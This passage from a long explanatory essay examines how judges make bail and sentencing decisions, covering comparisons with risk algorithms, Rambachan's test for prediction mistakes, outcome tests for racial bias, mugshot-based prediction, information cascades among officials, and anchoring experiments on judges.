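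Sunstein sees this bias as a central reason the model did better, because judges do especially badly with the riskiest defendants. Strict judges have the same problem. Sunstein points out in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2023) that they don't limit their strictness to the riskiest people. If they did, they could achieve the same reduction in crime while jailing only 48.2% as many defendants. We would expect this if judges sorted people by a fact that doesn't track risk well, although inconsistent decisions could also produce it.

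The evidence that judges give too much weight to the current charge is much weaker than the evidence that they predict badly. Sunstein notes that Kleinberg and colleagues devote only two brief sentences to it. He interprets the error as a result of availability, but the court data do not measure how vivid a charge seemed to the judge. Judges might also give the charge too much weight because they expect more criticism if someone accused of a violent crime absconds.

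Other research also suggests that the charge is a weak guide to whether people return to court. Vera Institute of Justice's *Risk levels are more predictive than charge severity* reports that in New Orleans, 11% of people charged with the most violent crimes failed to return, about the same as for low-level felonies such as theft. People with higher risk assessment scores were more likely to fail to return. But selective labels could hide a real effect of the charge if judges released only the most reliable people facing violent charges.

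Even if judges do overweight the charge as a predictor, this may be deliberate. Some American courts use a decision matrix, an official grid that combines a defendant's risk score with the charge to recommend whether and how to release the defendant. *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices*, a study of these grids, found that they weight the charge more heavily than the risk assessment. As a result, risk assessments probably explain only 20% to 36% of the variation in decisions, given how often judges usually follow the recommendations. A judge who follows such a grid will appear to have current offense bias, but the grid's designers made the error, if it is one.

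### A test that gives judges the benefit of the doubt

The earlier estimate that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic prediction mistakes comes from a test that Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, designed to allow for a judge's own level of caution and for information missing from the data. The method, which Rambachan's 2022 working paper describes in detail, has five steps:

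1. Decide which recorded facts might affect how much risk a judge is willing to accept, such as the defendant's age. Compare only defendants who are alike in those respects.
2. Use the outcomes of defendants released by other judges to predict each person's risk of missing a hearing, then sort people into ten bands from the lowest risk to the highest.
3. For each band, find how many of the defendants released by the judge missed a hearing.
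4. For each band, calculate the highest possible rate among the defendants the judge detained.
5. Look for a misranking, where the people the judge released from one band missed hearings more often than the people detained from another band possibly could have.

Step 4 relies on more lenient judges who hear a similar mix of cases. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants in a low-risk band and releases 60, of whom 3 miss a hearing. Lenient judges release 90 out of 100 similar defendants, of whom 5 miss a hearing. Even if the other 10 would all have missed theirs, the total for the 100 would be at most 15. The defendants the first judge released account for 3 of these, so at most 12 of the 40 the judge detained, or 30%, would have missed a hearing.

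If 45% of the people the same judge releases from a high-risk band miss a hearing, the judge has misranked the two groups by risk. No single cut-off can explain both decisions, provided the groups are alike in every way that could affect how much risk the judge accepts.

Private information can't explain them either. Suppose a judge accurately predicts each person's risk from everything the judge knows, and uses a cut-off of 35%. Everyone released would have a risk at or below 35%, and everyone detained would have a risk at or above it, so the same would be true of the averages in every band. Knowing more about each person could change whom the judge releases, but it couldn't make the released people in one band riskier on average than the detained people in another.

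### What the test assumes

Rambachan proves that the test can't work without assumptions about both the judge's aims and the missing outcomes. If every recorded fact could affect how much risk a judge accepts, the judge could justify any set of decisions by using a different cut-off for each kind of defendant. Without some limit on the missing outcomes, it is always possible that every detained defendant would have missed the hearing and that the judge knew this.

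The limit on the missing outcomes is valid only if cases go to judges more or less at random. Rambachan checked whether lenient and strict judges in New York received similar defendants at the same courthouse and time. The differences were small, and there was no statistical sign of a problem in the full sample or in any subgroup except young Black defendants. This exception matters somewhat, because most of the judges' largest misrankings involved Black defendants.

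The assumption about judges' aims is harder to check. It allows facts that aren't in the data to help the judge predict risk, but not to change how much risk the judge accepts. Rambachan and Ludwig give family circumstances as an example of what could violate it. If a defendant is the only carer for a disabled parent, the caring duties might make a missed hearing more likely and also make detention more harmful. A judge who released such defendants, knowing the risk, could fail the test without mispredicting anything. A failed test therefore means that either the judge's predictions or this assumption was wrong.

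### At least five of 25 judges

Rambachan applied the test to New York City cases from November 2008 to November 2013. After some exclusions, the data covered about 569,000 release decisions by 265 judges. The test needs many decisions by the same person, so Rambachan used only the 25 busiest judges, each of whom had decided at least 5,000 cases. Even these judges had too few cases to compare defendants on every recorded fact, so the test groups people into risk bands. Reducing all the facts to yes or no still leaves 134,062 combinations, with about four cases in each.

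Rambachan repeated the test with different assumptions about which facts could affect how much risk a judge accepts.

| Facts that may affect the risk a judge accepts | Judges who failed | After correction for testing 25 judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

Rambachan corrects for testing 25 judges separately. With up to a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, about one false alarm could be expected even if no judge made mistakes. The correction limits the chance of any false alarm across all 25 tests to 5%. The finding that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes refers to at least five of the 25 busiest judges. Rambachan did not test the other 240, who may be better or worse.

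The results were similar when Rambachan counted new arrests as well as missed hearings. In another version, judges had to predict both whether defendants could pay a given amount of bail and whether they would appear, and at least 32% of them failed. Rambachan and Ludwig point out that in 2019 New York changed the conditions under which judges can set bail, so these older figures may not describe judges there now.

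The last row of the table, which is relevant to Sunstein's argument, compares people charged with felonies only with each other, and people charged with less serious crimes only with each other. If judges simply accepted less risk from people accused of felonies, this comparison should have excused some of their decisions, but more judges failed. This is probably because Rambachan made new risk bands within each group, which can reveal errors that broader bands average out.

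A general preference for being tough on felonies doesn't explain the mistakes. Confusion between felonies and lesser crimes can't fully explain them, because the mistakes appear within each group. Judges may be reacting too strongly to smaller differences between charges, or to something else. Rambachan's results are compatible with current offense bias but don't show that it causes the mistakes.

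### Too little difference between safe and risky defendants

Rambachan also measured how the judges who failed the test went wrong, by comparing the highest and lowest risk bands. Suppose the true risk of missing a hearing is 80% in the highest band and 20% in the lowest, but the judge acts as if the risks were 67% and 33%. The true odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, so they are 16 times higher in the highest band. The judge's odds are about 2 to 1 and 1 to 2, so they are only four times higher. Dividing 4 by 16 gives 0.25, and any figure below 1 means the judge underreacts to differences in risk.

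The figure was below 1 wherever the data were precise enough to tell. For each judge who failed, the largest misranking involved the two safest or the two riskiest of the ten bands. These judges treated the safest and riskiest defendants too much alike.

Leaving out a useful fact tends to cause this kind of underreaction. In the first example, the true risks ran from 10% to 60%, but the judge who ignored the charge gave estimates from 14% to 56%. Underreaction also fits Sunstein's account, because someone who focuses on a weak predictor will miss differences in the stronger ones. But a judge who considered every fact and cautiously kept all estimates close to the average would underreact too. Rambachan suggests that inattention may be responsible but didn't test for it.

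The test would miss many omissions. The judge who ignores the charge, for example, wants to detain only people with a risk above 50%, but detains two groups with true risks of 60% and 40% and releases two with true risks of 30% and 10%. Everyone detained is riskier than everyone released, so there is no misranking. The decisions are the same as those of a judge who sees both facts, predicts perfectly and uses a cut-off of 35%. But by the first judge's own 50% standard, the 100 people in the 40% group are in jail by mistake.

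The judge who swapped the weights could fail the test, because that judge releases people with a 40% risk and detains people with a 30% risk. A judge who looked only at the charge could fail it too. The test therefore detects errors that put defendants in the wrong order. An error that leaves the order intact can look like strictness or leniency, so a judge can pass the test and still make inaccurate predictions.

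### What the judge knew and the researcher didn't

Judges can reply that they know things about defendants that researchers don't, or that they have a different aim from the one researchers measured. Good evidence supports both replies.

The Houston records that Manchanda and colleagues read include information that magistrates had but the county's data didn't show. One magistrate granted a personal bond partly because the defendant had been in custody in another jurisdiction. In an assault case, the magistrate noted the wife's injuries and a mark on a child's cheek, and called the defendant a risk to his wife. That magistrate was worried about the wife's safety, which is a separate concern from whether the defendant would miss a hearing.

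Of the claims based on the New York studies, Sunstein's is the most vulnerable to these replies, because it depends on Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison of judges with a model. Kleinberg's team did check whether concern about violent crime or racial disparities could explain the results. Sunstein adds that flight risk and crime risk are closely correlated, so judges trying to prevent crime should want to detain many of the same people as judges trying to prevent missed hearings. New York also told its judges to consider only the risk that defendants wouldn't appear. This makes it harder to justify giving the charge heavy weight as a way to pursue a legal aim, although judges may have had that aim anyway.

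But Rambachan argues that comparing all the judges with one model requires the strong assumptions that they all accept the same level of risk, whatever the kind of defendant, and have equally good private information. Rambachan's own test needs none of these assumptions, because it examines each judge separately and allows for any private information that helps predict the outcome. If the assignment of cases was close to random, the test almost completely rules out the reply that judges were using private information. It rules out the reply that judges had other aims only for the aims it allows for, such as being more lenient towards young defendants, and not for concerns like the carer's family duties.

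If judges know something important that an algorithm doesn't, overriding its recommendations should make decisions more accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. This is strong evidence against the idea that judges' extra knowledge usually makes up for their mistakes. However, an override meant to protect a witness, for example, could count as an error if the study measured a different outcome.

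Rambachan found signs that private information may still be valuable in some cases. He compared the decisions of judges who failed the test with those of a statistical rule, using a score that penalized both missed hearings and detention. Because some outcomes were missing, the comparison used the worst score consistent with the data. Using the rule to decide only the cases of the safest and riskiest defendants never did worse than the judges, and improved the score by up to 20%.

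Letting the rule decide every case worked less well. If detaining someone unnecessarily was 30% to 80% as bad as releasing someone who missed a hearing, the rule did no better than these judges, and in some cases did up to 25% worse. Replacing judges who had passed the test could also lower the score. Rambachan suggests that in these cases the judges' private information may have been worth more than the rule's better use of the recorded facts.

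## Race, appearance and earlier decisions as shortcuts

A judge's private information includes how the defendant looks. Judges may use appearance, race or another official's opinion in place of something they can't easily assess, such as whether the defendant is dangerous.

In *An Integration of Theories to Explain Judicial Discretion* (1991), the sociologist Celesta Albonetti applied Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality to sentencing. Simon argued that people with limited time and information settle for a workable decision instead of the best one. Judges want to know whether an offender will commit another crime, but they can't find out in time. Albonetti argued that they reduce this uncertainty by relying on experience, habit and stereotypes, including stereotypes that link race to reoffending.

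Darrell Steffensmeier, Jeffery Ulmer and John Kramer developed a similar account in *The Interaction of Race, Gender, and Age in Criminal Sentencing* (1998). They think judges have three "focal concerns": how blameworthy the offender is, how much protection the community needs, and what practical effects the sentence will have, for example on a crowded prison or the offender's children. Judges seldom know enough to assess these properly, so they develop a "perceptual shorthand" based partly on race, sex and age. Steffensmeier and his co-authors found that Pennsylvania judges sentenced young Black men more harshly than any other group, even after accounting for offence and criminal record.

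The theory fits that finding, but it would fit many others too. If judges are lenient with women, they could see women as less blameworthy, less dangerous or more likely to have children at home. Gigerenzer made the same complaint about labels such as "representativeness". Sentencing data also can't easily show whether a stereotype led the judge into error, because a sentence has no later outcome that shows whether it was correct. Bail data can show such errors at least in part, because bail decisions do have later outcomes.

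### An accurate stereotype can still misjudge people

Suppose a court hears 100 defendants from each of two neighbourhoods. Their risk of missing a hearing depends only on whether they can easily get to court, but the judge doesn't ask about that. The judge knows how often people from each neighbourhood miss hearings, and detains anyone whose estimated risk is above 25%.

| Neighbourhood | Can easily get to court | Defendants | True risk | Judge's estimate |
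|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | no | 60 | 40% | 28% |
| Northside | yes | 40 | 10% | 28% |
| Southside | no | 30 | 40% | 19% |
| Southside | yes | 70 | 10% | 19% |

The judge detains everyone from Northside, including 40 people with a risk of 10%, and releases everyone from Southside, including 30 people with a risk of 40%. The judge would have identified all 70 by asking each person one question about transport.

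The judge's belief that Northside defendants are riskier is accurate, because 28% of them would miss a hearing, compared with 19% in Southside. If Northside's figure were also 19%, the belief would be a false stereotype. If the judge thought the figure was 45% when it was 28%, the stereotype would be exaggerated. Data on outcomes could correct a false or exaggerated stereotype, but they would only confirm an accurate one, and the 40 people would stay in jail.

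American law doesn't excuse a discriminatory rule just because it is accurate. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, explain that judges may not discriminate by race even when race carries information about risk. A rule that never mentions race can also be unlawful under the doctrine of disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion, because the requirement excluded many Black workers and had little to do with how well people did the job. Under later rulings, even a requirement that does predict performance can be illegal if the employer could reasonably achieve the same goal with less disparity.

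A proxy may also be accurate because of earlier unfairness. If the police patrol Northside more heavily, its residents will have longer criminal records than people elsewhere who behave the same way. A judge who considers only records, not race or address, will then treat equally risky people differently.

### The last defendant a judge is willing to release

The economist Gary Becker proposed testing for bias by comparing outcomes. Suppose a judge releases white defendants with a risk of misconduct of up to 40% but Black defendants only up to 30%. Among the released defendants right at the cut-off, whom economists call marginal defendants, the white defendants will then commit misconduct more often than the Black defendants.

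Comparing the average outcomes of everyone a judge released is not a reliable test of racial bias. A judge might release all defendants whose risk is below 30%, but if most of the white defendants have a risk of 5% and most of the Black defendants 25%, the released Black defendants will do worse on average. The judge would then seem to be biased in favour of Black defendants.

Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, identified the marginal defendants by comparing strict and lenient judges who received similar cases more or less at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and 12 of them are rearrested before their case ends, while a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 and 15 are rearrested. The ten extra releases added three rearrests, so the rate for marginal defendants is about 30%. Arnold and colleagues calculated this rate separately for white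 and Black defendants, using 162,836 cases from Philadelphia and 93,417 from weekend hearings in Miami.

An estimated 23.6% of marginal white defendants had a new arrest, compared with 1.4% of marginal Black defendants. The gap is 22.2 percentage points, and a second method gave 23.1. It is statistically significant (p = 0.027) but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 42 points, which we calculated from the standard error. A simple comparison of everyone released would have shown a gap in the opposite direction, with slightly more new arrests among Black defendants than white defendants.

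Most of the evidence comes from Miami, where the weekend judges normally preside over trials and hear bail cases only once or twice a year. The gap there was 25.1 points. For Philadelphia's full-time bail judges it was 4.5 points, but the data covered only seven judges. The confidence interval runs from about −31 to 40, so the estimate is too imprecise to rule out bias among them.

### Animus or exaggeration?

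Arnold and colleagues think the Miami judges relied on an exaggerated stereotype and were probably not hostile to Black defendants. White and Black judges showed similar bias, and less experienced Miami judges seemed more biased than experienced ones. Experience should correct a mistaken belief but has no obvious effect on dislike. Both findings are weak evidence, because the estimates for white and Black judges are imprecise and the difference by experience isn't statistically significant by their main method (p = 0.193).

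They also show how a small real difference could turn into a large imagined one, using a model by the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues. People in this model overestimate whatever is more common in one group than in another. If *b* is the share of Black defendants in some risk category and *w* is the share of white defendants in it, a judge believes that the Black share is:

believed share = b × (b/w)^θ ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all categories)

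When θ is zero, beliefs are accurate. Suppose 30% of Black defendants and 25% of white defendants are high-risk, and θ is 2. The expression is 0.30 × (0.30/0.25)², or 0.432, for high-risk Black defendants and 0.70 × (0.70/0.75)², or 0.610, for other Black defendants. The judge therefore believes that 0.432/(0.432 + 0.610), or 41%, of Black defendants are high-risk. That is 16 points above the actual rate for white defendants, while the true difference is 5 points.

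In the two cities, 68.8% of Black defendants were released. Arnold and colleagues calculate that 70.8% would have been if judges had applied the cut-off they used for white defendants. A θ of 1.9 would account for this difference. Judges would then put the average Black defendant's risk of a new arrest at 28.8% instead of the true 23.5%. Because Arnold and colleagues chose θ to fit the difference, the calculation shows that a modest exaggeration would be enough to produce it, but not that judges exaggerate.

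### A dispute over the test

Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, argue that outcome tests can give the wrong answer when a judge's cut-off depends on something other than race that researchers can't see, even if the researchers know exactly how marginal defendants behave.

For example, a judge might accept a 40% risk for defendants with young children and 20% for everyone else, whatever their race. If the marginal white defendants are mostly parents and the marginal Black defendants mostly aren't, the white defendants will have nearly twice the rate of new arrests. The test will then indicate bias against Black defendants, although the judge ignored race. The test can also miss bias or get its direction wrong. Another judge might accept 10 points less risk from Black defendants, which lowers their limits to 30% for parents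 and 10% for others. If this judge's marginal Black defendants are parents and the marginal white ones aren't, the rates will be 30% for Black defendants and 20% for white defendants, and the test will indicate bias against white defendants.

Canay and colleagues show that the test works if each judge uses a single cut-off for all defendants of the same race. They doubt that researchers can assume this, since judges may reasonably consider a defendant's job or family.

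In *Comment on Canay, Mogstad, and Mountjoy (2020)*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2020) reply that Canay and colleagues define bias too narrowly. They imagine two postcodes where defendants are equally risky. In one, 99% of defendants are Black, and in the other 1% are. A judge hostile to Black people sets a stricter standard for everyone in the first postcode. Canay and colleagues would compare Black and white defendants from the same postcode, find that the judge treated them alike, and call the judge unbiased. Arnold and colleagues count a judge as biased if accurate predictions and a single cut-off can't explain the gap between Black and white defendants at the margin.

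The postcode example strongly supports the broader definition, but the critics were right that the original article's formal definition compared defendants who were alike in everything except race. Arnold and colleagues later corrected it in their online appendix, where they describe the original wording as "insufficiently precise". They also report there that the gap was 23.8 points after they reweighted the cases so that white and Black defendants had the same recorded characteristics. Differences in charges or criminal records therefore probably don't explain the gap, though unrecorded facts, such as whether a defendant has young children, still could.

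On the broader definition, the test can rule out a judge who predicts risk accurately from any set of information and applies one cut-off to everyone (Hull, 2021, *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*). Such a judge must have equal rates for marginal white and Black defendants. A gap can't show whether the cause is hostility, mistaken beliefs or some other aim, such as keeping parents with their children.

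Hull also shows that the pattern of marginal risks can narrow down the explanation. A judge who predicts accurately releases the safest people first, so each further release should be riskier than the last. In the first version of their critique, Canay and colleagues noted that the marginal risks estimated from Miami and Philadelphia don't seem to rise steadily. The estimate for marginal Black defendants, 1.4%, is also surprisingly low. According to Arnold and colleagues, it means these defendants were safer than the average Black defendant whom judges released. By Hull's reasoning, hostility combined with accurate predictions wouldn't produce this pattern. The judges were probably mispredicting risk or pursuing another aim, although a pattern estimated across many judges may not describe any one of them.

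If the judges' predictions were wrong, they harmed Black defendants, whether the judges were reacting to race itself, a postcode or a type of charge.

### Equally risky defendants in New York

Even if every judge passed the marginal test, equally risky people could have different chances of release. The judge who relied on Northside's average, for instance, would pass it by predicting accurately from limited information and using one cut-off. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's New York study therefore compares how often judges release white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. They count both missed hearings and new arrests as misconduct.

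The table gives a made-up example for one judge.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Would commit misconduct if released | 30 | 40 |
| Released, and committed misconduct | 20 | 20 |
| Released, and did not | 60 | 50 |
| Release rate among those who would | 67% | 50% |
| Release rate among those who would not | 86% | 83% |

The judge released 80% of white defendants and 70% of Black defendants, a gap of 10 points. Some of that gap exists because more of the Black defendants would have committed misconduct. We can remove this part by assuming that 35% of each group would have committed misconduct. The release rates then become 79.0% and 71.7%, and the gap falls to 7.4 points.

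Selective labels make the second row of the table hard to fill in. Arnold and colleagues estimate it by extrapolating from the most lenient judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. As judges release a larger share of their defendants, the misconduct rate among those released gets closer to the rate for the whole group.

Arnold and colleagues applied the method to 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. White defendants' release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than that of Black defendants at the same court and time. Arnold and colleagues attribute 4.2 of those points, or 62%, to judges treating equally risky people differently, and they estimate that 87% of the judges contributed to the disparity. When they compared defendants with similar charges and criminal records, the 4.2 points fell by only 0.7, so charges and records explain little of the difference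 in treatment.

A further statistical model suggests that the 4.2 points come partly from racial bias and partly from accurate predictions based on race or things associated with it. Better information about average risk would therefore remove only part of the disparity. The results also complicate the idea that experience cures bias, because the disparity was larger among judges who weren't newly appointed. The pattern in Miami was the opposite, although the two studies measure different things.

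These estimates depend on extending the trend correctly beyond the most lenient real judges. They also measure risk by each person's likelihood of a new arrest, so if the police arrest Black defendants more readily for the same conduct, those defendants appear riskier and the estimates may understate the disparity. Arnold and colleagues report that the main result holds under other definitions of misconduct.

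### What a photograph predicts

Judges can see more about a defendant than race. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) trained an algorithm to predict detention in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, from mugshots alone. The mugshots accounted for up to half of the variation in judges' decisions that their best model could predict. The detention rate was 20.4 percentage points higher among the quarter of defendants the algorithm rated most likely to be detained than among the quarter it rated least likely. The gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

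To find out which facial features the algorithm relied on, Ludwig and Mullainathan used a second one to alter faces gradually so that the predicted chance of detention rose or fell. They then asked people to describe how the faces had changed. Two main features emerged from the descriptions, and judges were less likely to detain people with either one: a well-groomed appearance and a fuller, heavier face. Neither feature was just a substitute for race, age or sex, or for familiar impressions such as whether someone looks trustworthy.

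Court records alone can't show that judges were responding to the face. Someone who looks unkempt may be homeless or have been drinking, and the judge could have learned that from the file or at the hearing. Grooming may then simply correlate with a fact the judge considered openly. But if judges react to grooming itself, few are likely to know it, and no lawyer would think to object.

### Copying the last official

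A court with no time to make its own assessment can use another official's opinion instead. In one of the London courts Dhami studied, the three questions that predicted bail decisions all concerned what other officials had wanted or decided.

Suppose half of all defendants would miss their next hearing. The police, the prosecutor and the court each have their own evidence, which is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The table compares two ways of using that evidence.

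| How the officials decide | Chance that they are right when all three favour custody | Wrong decisions overall |
|---|---|---|
| Each judges independently and the majority wins | 93% | 22% |
| The prosecutor copies the police and the court copies the prosecutor | 70% | 30% |

When the prosecutor and the court copy the police, all three agree in every case, but their agreement is no more reliable than the police's opinion alone. If the police are wrong, the other two repeat the mistake. The next bench then sees that three officials have opposed release, and the case for custody looks stronger than it did at the start.

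This can happen even when everyone is reasonable. Suppose the police oppose bail, but the prosecutor has equally reliable evidence that favours release. The prosecutor has no reason to prefer either view and may as well follow the police. The prosecutor will then oppose bail whatever their own evidence shows, so the court learns nothing new from that opposition. If the court's evidence also favours release, the court faces the same tie and may resolve it the same way. The defendant then goes to jail even though two of the three officials had evidence for release. Economists call this an information cascade.

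Copying also passes on any bias in the first decision. If the police are too quick to oppose bail for people from Northside, the court will detain too many of them, even if nobody in the courtroom has a stereotype about Northside. A researcher who compared defendants with the same prosecution request would find that the court treated them alike.

The argument for deferring to earlier officials is that they may know more. A police officer may have spoken to the victim and checked the defendant's address, while a magistrate has a few minutes with a file. If the police are right 85% of the time and the court only 60%, the court should follow the police even when its own reading of the evidence differs, because the police are still right in 79% of those cases. The police view would then be the most valid cue available, and a court that relied on it alone would be using a good heuristic.

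Courts that defer to the police for good reason and courts that merely copy them both agree with the police nearly every time, so measuring agreement more precisely won't distinguish them. Researchers would have to look at what defendants did after release. Using cases from lenient benches that released nearly everyone, they could compare defendants whose release the police opposed with others whose files look the same to the court. If 30% of the first group and 15% of the second missed a hearing, the police knew something that wasn't in the file. If the rate was 20% in both groups, police opposition added no information beyond the file, though relying on it might still have saved a busy court some reading. The same comparison could show whether prosecutors add anything to what the police say. Researchers should also make it separately for each neighbourhood and racial group, because police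 opposition might predict missed hearings well for defendants from Southside but not at all for those from Northside.

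## Experiments on judges: ignored base rates and irrelevant numbers

Court records rarely show whether the cue a judge used was a good one. In an experiment, researchers write the case, so they can fix the right answer in advance or show judges an irrelevant number. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, did both with 167 American federal magistrate judges, who are trained lawyers, unlike most English magistrates. They tested for five errors that psychologists had already found in other people, and all five affected the judges' answers.

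### The falling barrel

One problem concerned a barrel that broke loose while workers were hoisting it into a warehouse, and injured a passer-by. Either the workers had secured it carelessly or the rope was faulty. Government inspectors had found that:

- carelessly secured barrels break loose 90% of the time
- properly secured barrels break loose 1% of the time
- workers secure 1 barrel in 1,000 carelessly.

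The judges had to say how likely it was that carelessness caused the accident, and could choose 0–25%, 26–50%, 51–75% or 76–100%.

The third figure is the base rate, which is how common carelessness is before anyone knows that a barrel has fallen. Combining it with the other two gives the answer:

careless, and the barrel falls: 0.001 × 0.90 = 0.00090

careful, and the barrel falls: 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999

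chance of carelessness, given a fall = 0.00090 ÷ (0.00090 + 0.00999) = 0.083

The right answer is therefore 8.3%. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich report in a later article, *Blinking on the Bench* (2007), that about 40% of the judges chose the correct range and about 40% chose the highest one. The choice between these ranges would decide the case, because a plaintiff in a civil claim must show that negligence is more likely than not.

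The judges who chose the highest range seem to have taken the 90% as their answer. But that is the chance of a fall when someone has been careless, and the judges needed the chance that someone had been careless, given that there was a fall. Judges who treat nightmares as evidence of abuse because abused children often have them make the same mistake, which psychologists call base-rate neglect.

Guthrie and colleagues think the judges did well, because fewer than 20% of doctors solved a nearly identical medical problem. *Inside the Judicial Mind* also found judges somewhat less prone to this kind of error than lay people. But with four ranges to choose from, a judge who guessed would be right a quarter of the time. The correct range is also wide enough to include the base rate, 0.1%, so a judge who just repeated that number would get credit. Probably fewer than 40% of the judges worked out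 the answer.

The right answer depends heavily on the warehouse. This table keeps the other two figures the same and changes only the base rate.

| Workers are careless with | Chance that carelessness caused the fall |
|---|---|
| 1 barrel in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 91 | 50% |
| 1 in 31 | 75% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |

"If a barrel falls, somebody was careless" is a good rule only if the warehouse is sloppy. The problem is based on *Byrne v Boadle*, an English case from 1863 in which the court reasoned in much this way but had no figures from inspectors. The judges in the experiment had a figure that showed the rule didn't fit, but many of them didn't use it.

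### Three puzzles for Florida judges

Guthrie and colleagues explain such errors with the intuitive-override model, in which a judge quickly forms an intuitive answer and sometimes corrects it by thinking it through. For the 2007 article, they gave Florida trial judges the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles collected by Shane Frederick. Each has a wrong answer that comes to mind almost immediately. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

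The 252 judges who answered all three puzzles got an average of 1.23 right, compared with 1.18 for students at the University of Michigan and 1.43 for students at Harvard. About 31% of the judges got none right and 15% got all three. On the bat-and-ball puzzle, 181 judges were wrong, and 175 of them said 10 cents. Those 175 guessed, on average, that 91% of the judges in the room would solve it, while the judges who had solved it guessed 65%.

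The results suggest that judges reason much like other well-educated people. But the results can't show how often intuition misleads judges in court, because Frederick chose puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. The same judges would have scored very well on puzzles in which that answer is right. Guthrie and colleagues accept that judges take more care over real cases than over puzzles at a conference, but suspect that more motivated judges would get similar scores.

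### Numbers that should not count

Anchoring is easier to test because the researcher doesn't need to know the correct award or sentence. The researcher only has to give two groups of judges the same case, show each group a different number, and see whether their decisions differ.

In the 2001 study, Guthrie and colleagues asked judges to set damages for a badly injured plaintiff. Some first ruled on a request to dismiss the case for allegedly falling short of the $75,000 minimum for that kind of claim in federal court. The injuries were obviously worth more, and all but two judges rejected the request. In a later experiment, the plaintiff was a teacher who had lost his right arm. Some judges heard that his lawyer had demanded $10 million in failed settlement talks, while the others heard only that he wanted a significant payment.

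| Number that some judges saw | Average award without it | Average award with it |
|---|---|---|
| $75,000 minimum | $1,249,000 | $882,000 |
| $10 million demand | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |

Much of the large effect in the second result comes from a minority of judges. The median award rose only from $700,000 to $1 million, while the 75th percentile rose from $1 million to $3 million.

Lawyers with weak claims may be less likely to ask for $10 million, so a settlement demand of that size could also be evidence about the injury, even though the law forbids judges from using it. The experiment shows that judges found it hard to ignore a number they weren't allowed to consider, which is different from being influenced by an uninformative number.

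*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested whether a number that carries no information about a case still affects the sentence. Participants read about a woman caught stealing from a supermarket for the twelfth time. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes two versions of the experiment. In one, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read that the prosecutor wanted either three or nine months on probation, and that this number was random. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or about right, and then chose a sentence. In the other, participants produced the demand themselves by rolling dice, which the researchers had loaded to give three or nine. In both versions, people who saw the nine gave longer sentences than people who saw the three, although 79% of those who rolled the dice said the number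 was irrelevant to their decision.

According to Englich, junior lawyers who had only begun to deal with criminal cases rolled the dice, while the experienced professionals took part in the version without dice. A well-known retelling by Kahneman, which Quotewise reproduces, wrongly has German judges with more than fifteen years' experience rolling them.

Both groups were small. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), lists 52 people for the dice and 39 for the other version. It measures each effect by Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. For the dice, d was 0.80. If sentences follow a bell curve, someone who rolled nine would give a longer sentence than someone who rolled three about 71% of the time, compared with 50% if the roll had no effect. For the experienced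 professionals, d was 0.71, but the confidence interval barely excludes zero.

Other researchers have found similar effects with numbers that judges might meet in real cases. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie tested more than 600 trial judges in three countries for *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* and found that judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months rather than years. On The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, the same researchers report that judges gave the more serious of two offenders far less time when they sentenced the minor offender first.

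### How large the effect is, and whether experts escape it

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. Some studies compared people who saw a number with people who saw none, and others compared a high number with a low one. The table gives the average d for each design.

| | Number v. no number | High v. low number |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| All studies, corrected for publication bias | 0.40 | 0.62 |
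| Legal professionals | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Lay people | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant numbers only | 0.52 | 0.72 |

The second row corrects for the likelihood that studies with small or null results remain unpublished. This reduces the effect by about a third, but it is still substantial.

Legal professionals were slightly less affected than lay people in both designs, but neither difference is statistically significant. Expertise may still help, because the two groups mostly took part in different studies with different cases, and the "professionals" included 244 law students. But if training and experience gave strong protection, a gap should be easier to see. Englich reports that experienced judges felt much surer of their sentences than junior lawyers did, although the number had influenced both groups equally.

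Research outside the law also supports the basic effect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger meta-analysis with 2,601 effect sizes, found an average effect that was large even after correction for publication bias. It found a smaller effect, or none, for incidental numbers, which people see but never have to compare with their answer. *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists two large preregistered attempts that found no sign of anchoring from numbers people couldn't consciously see.

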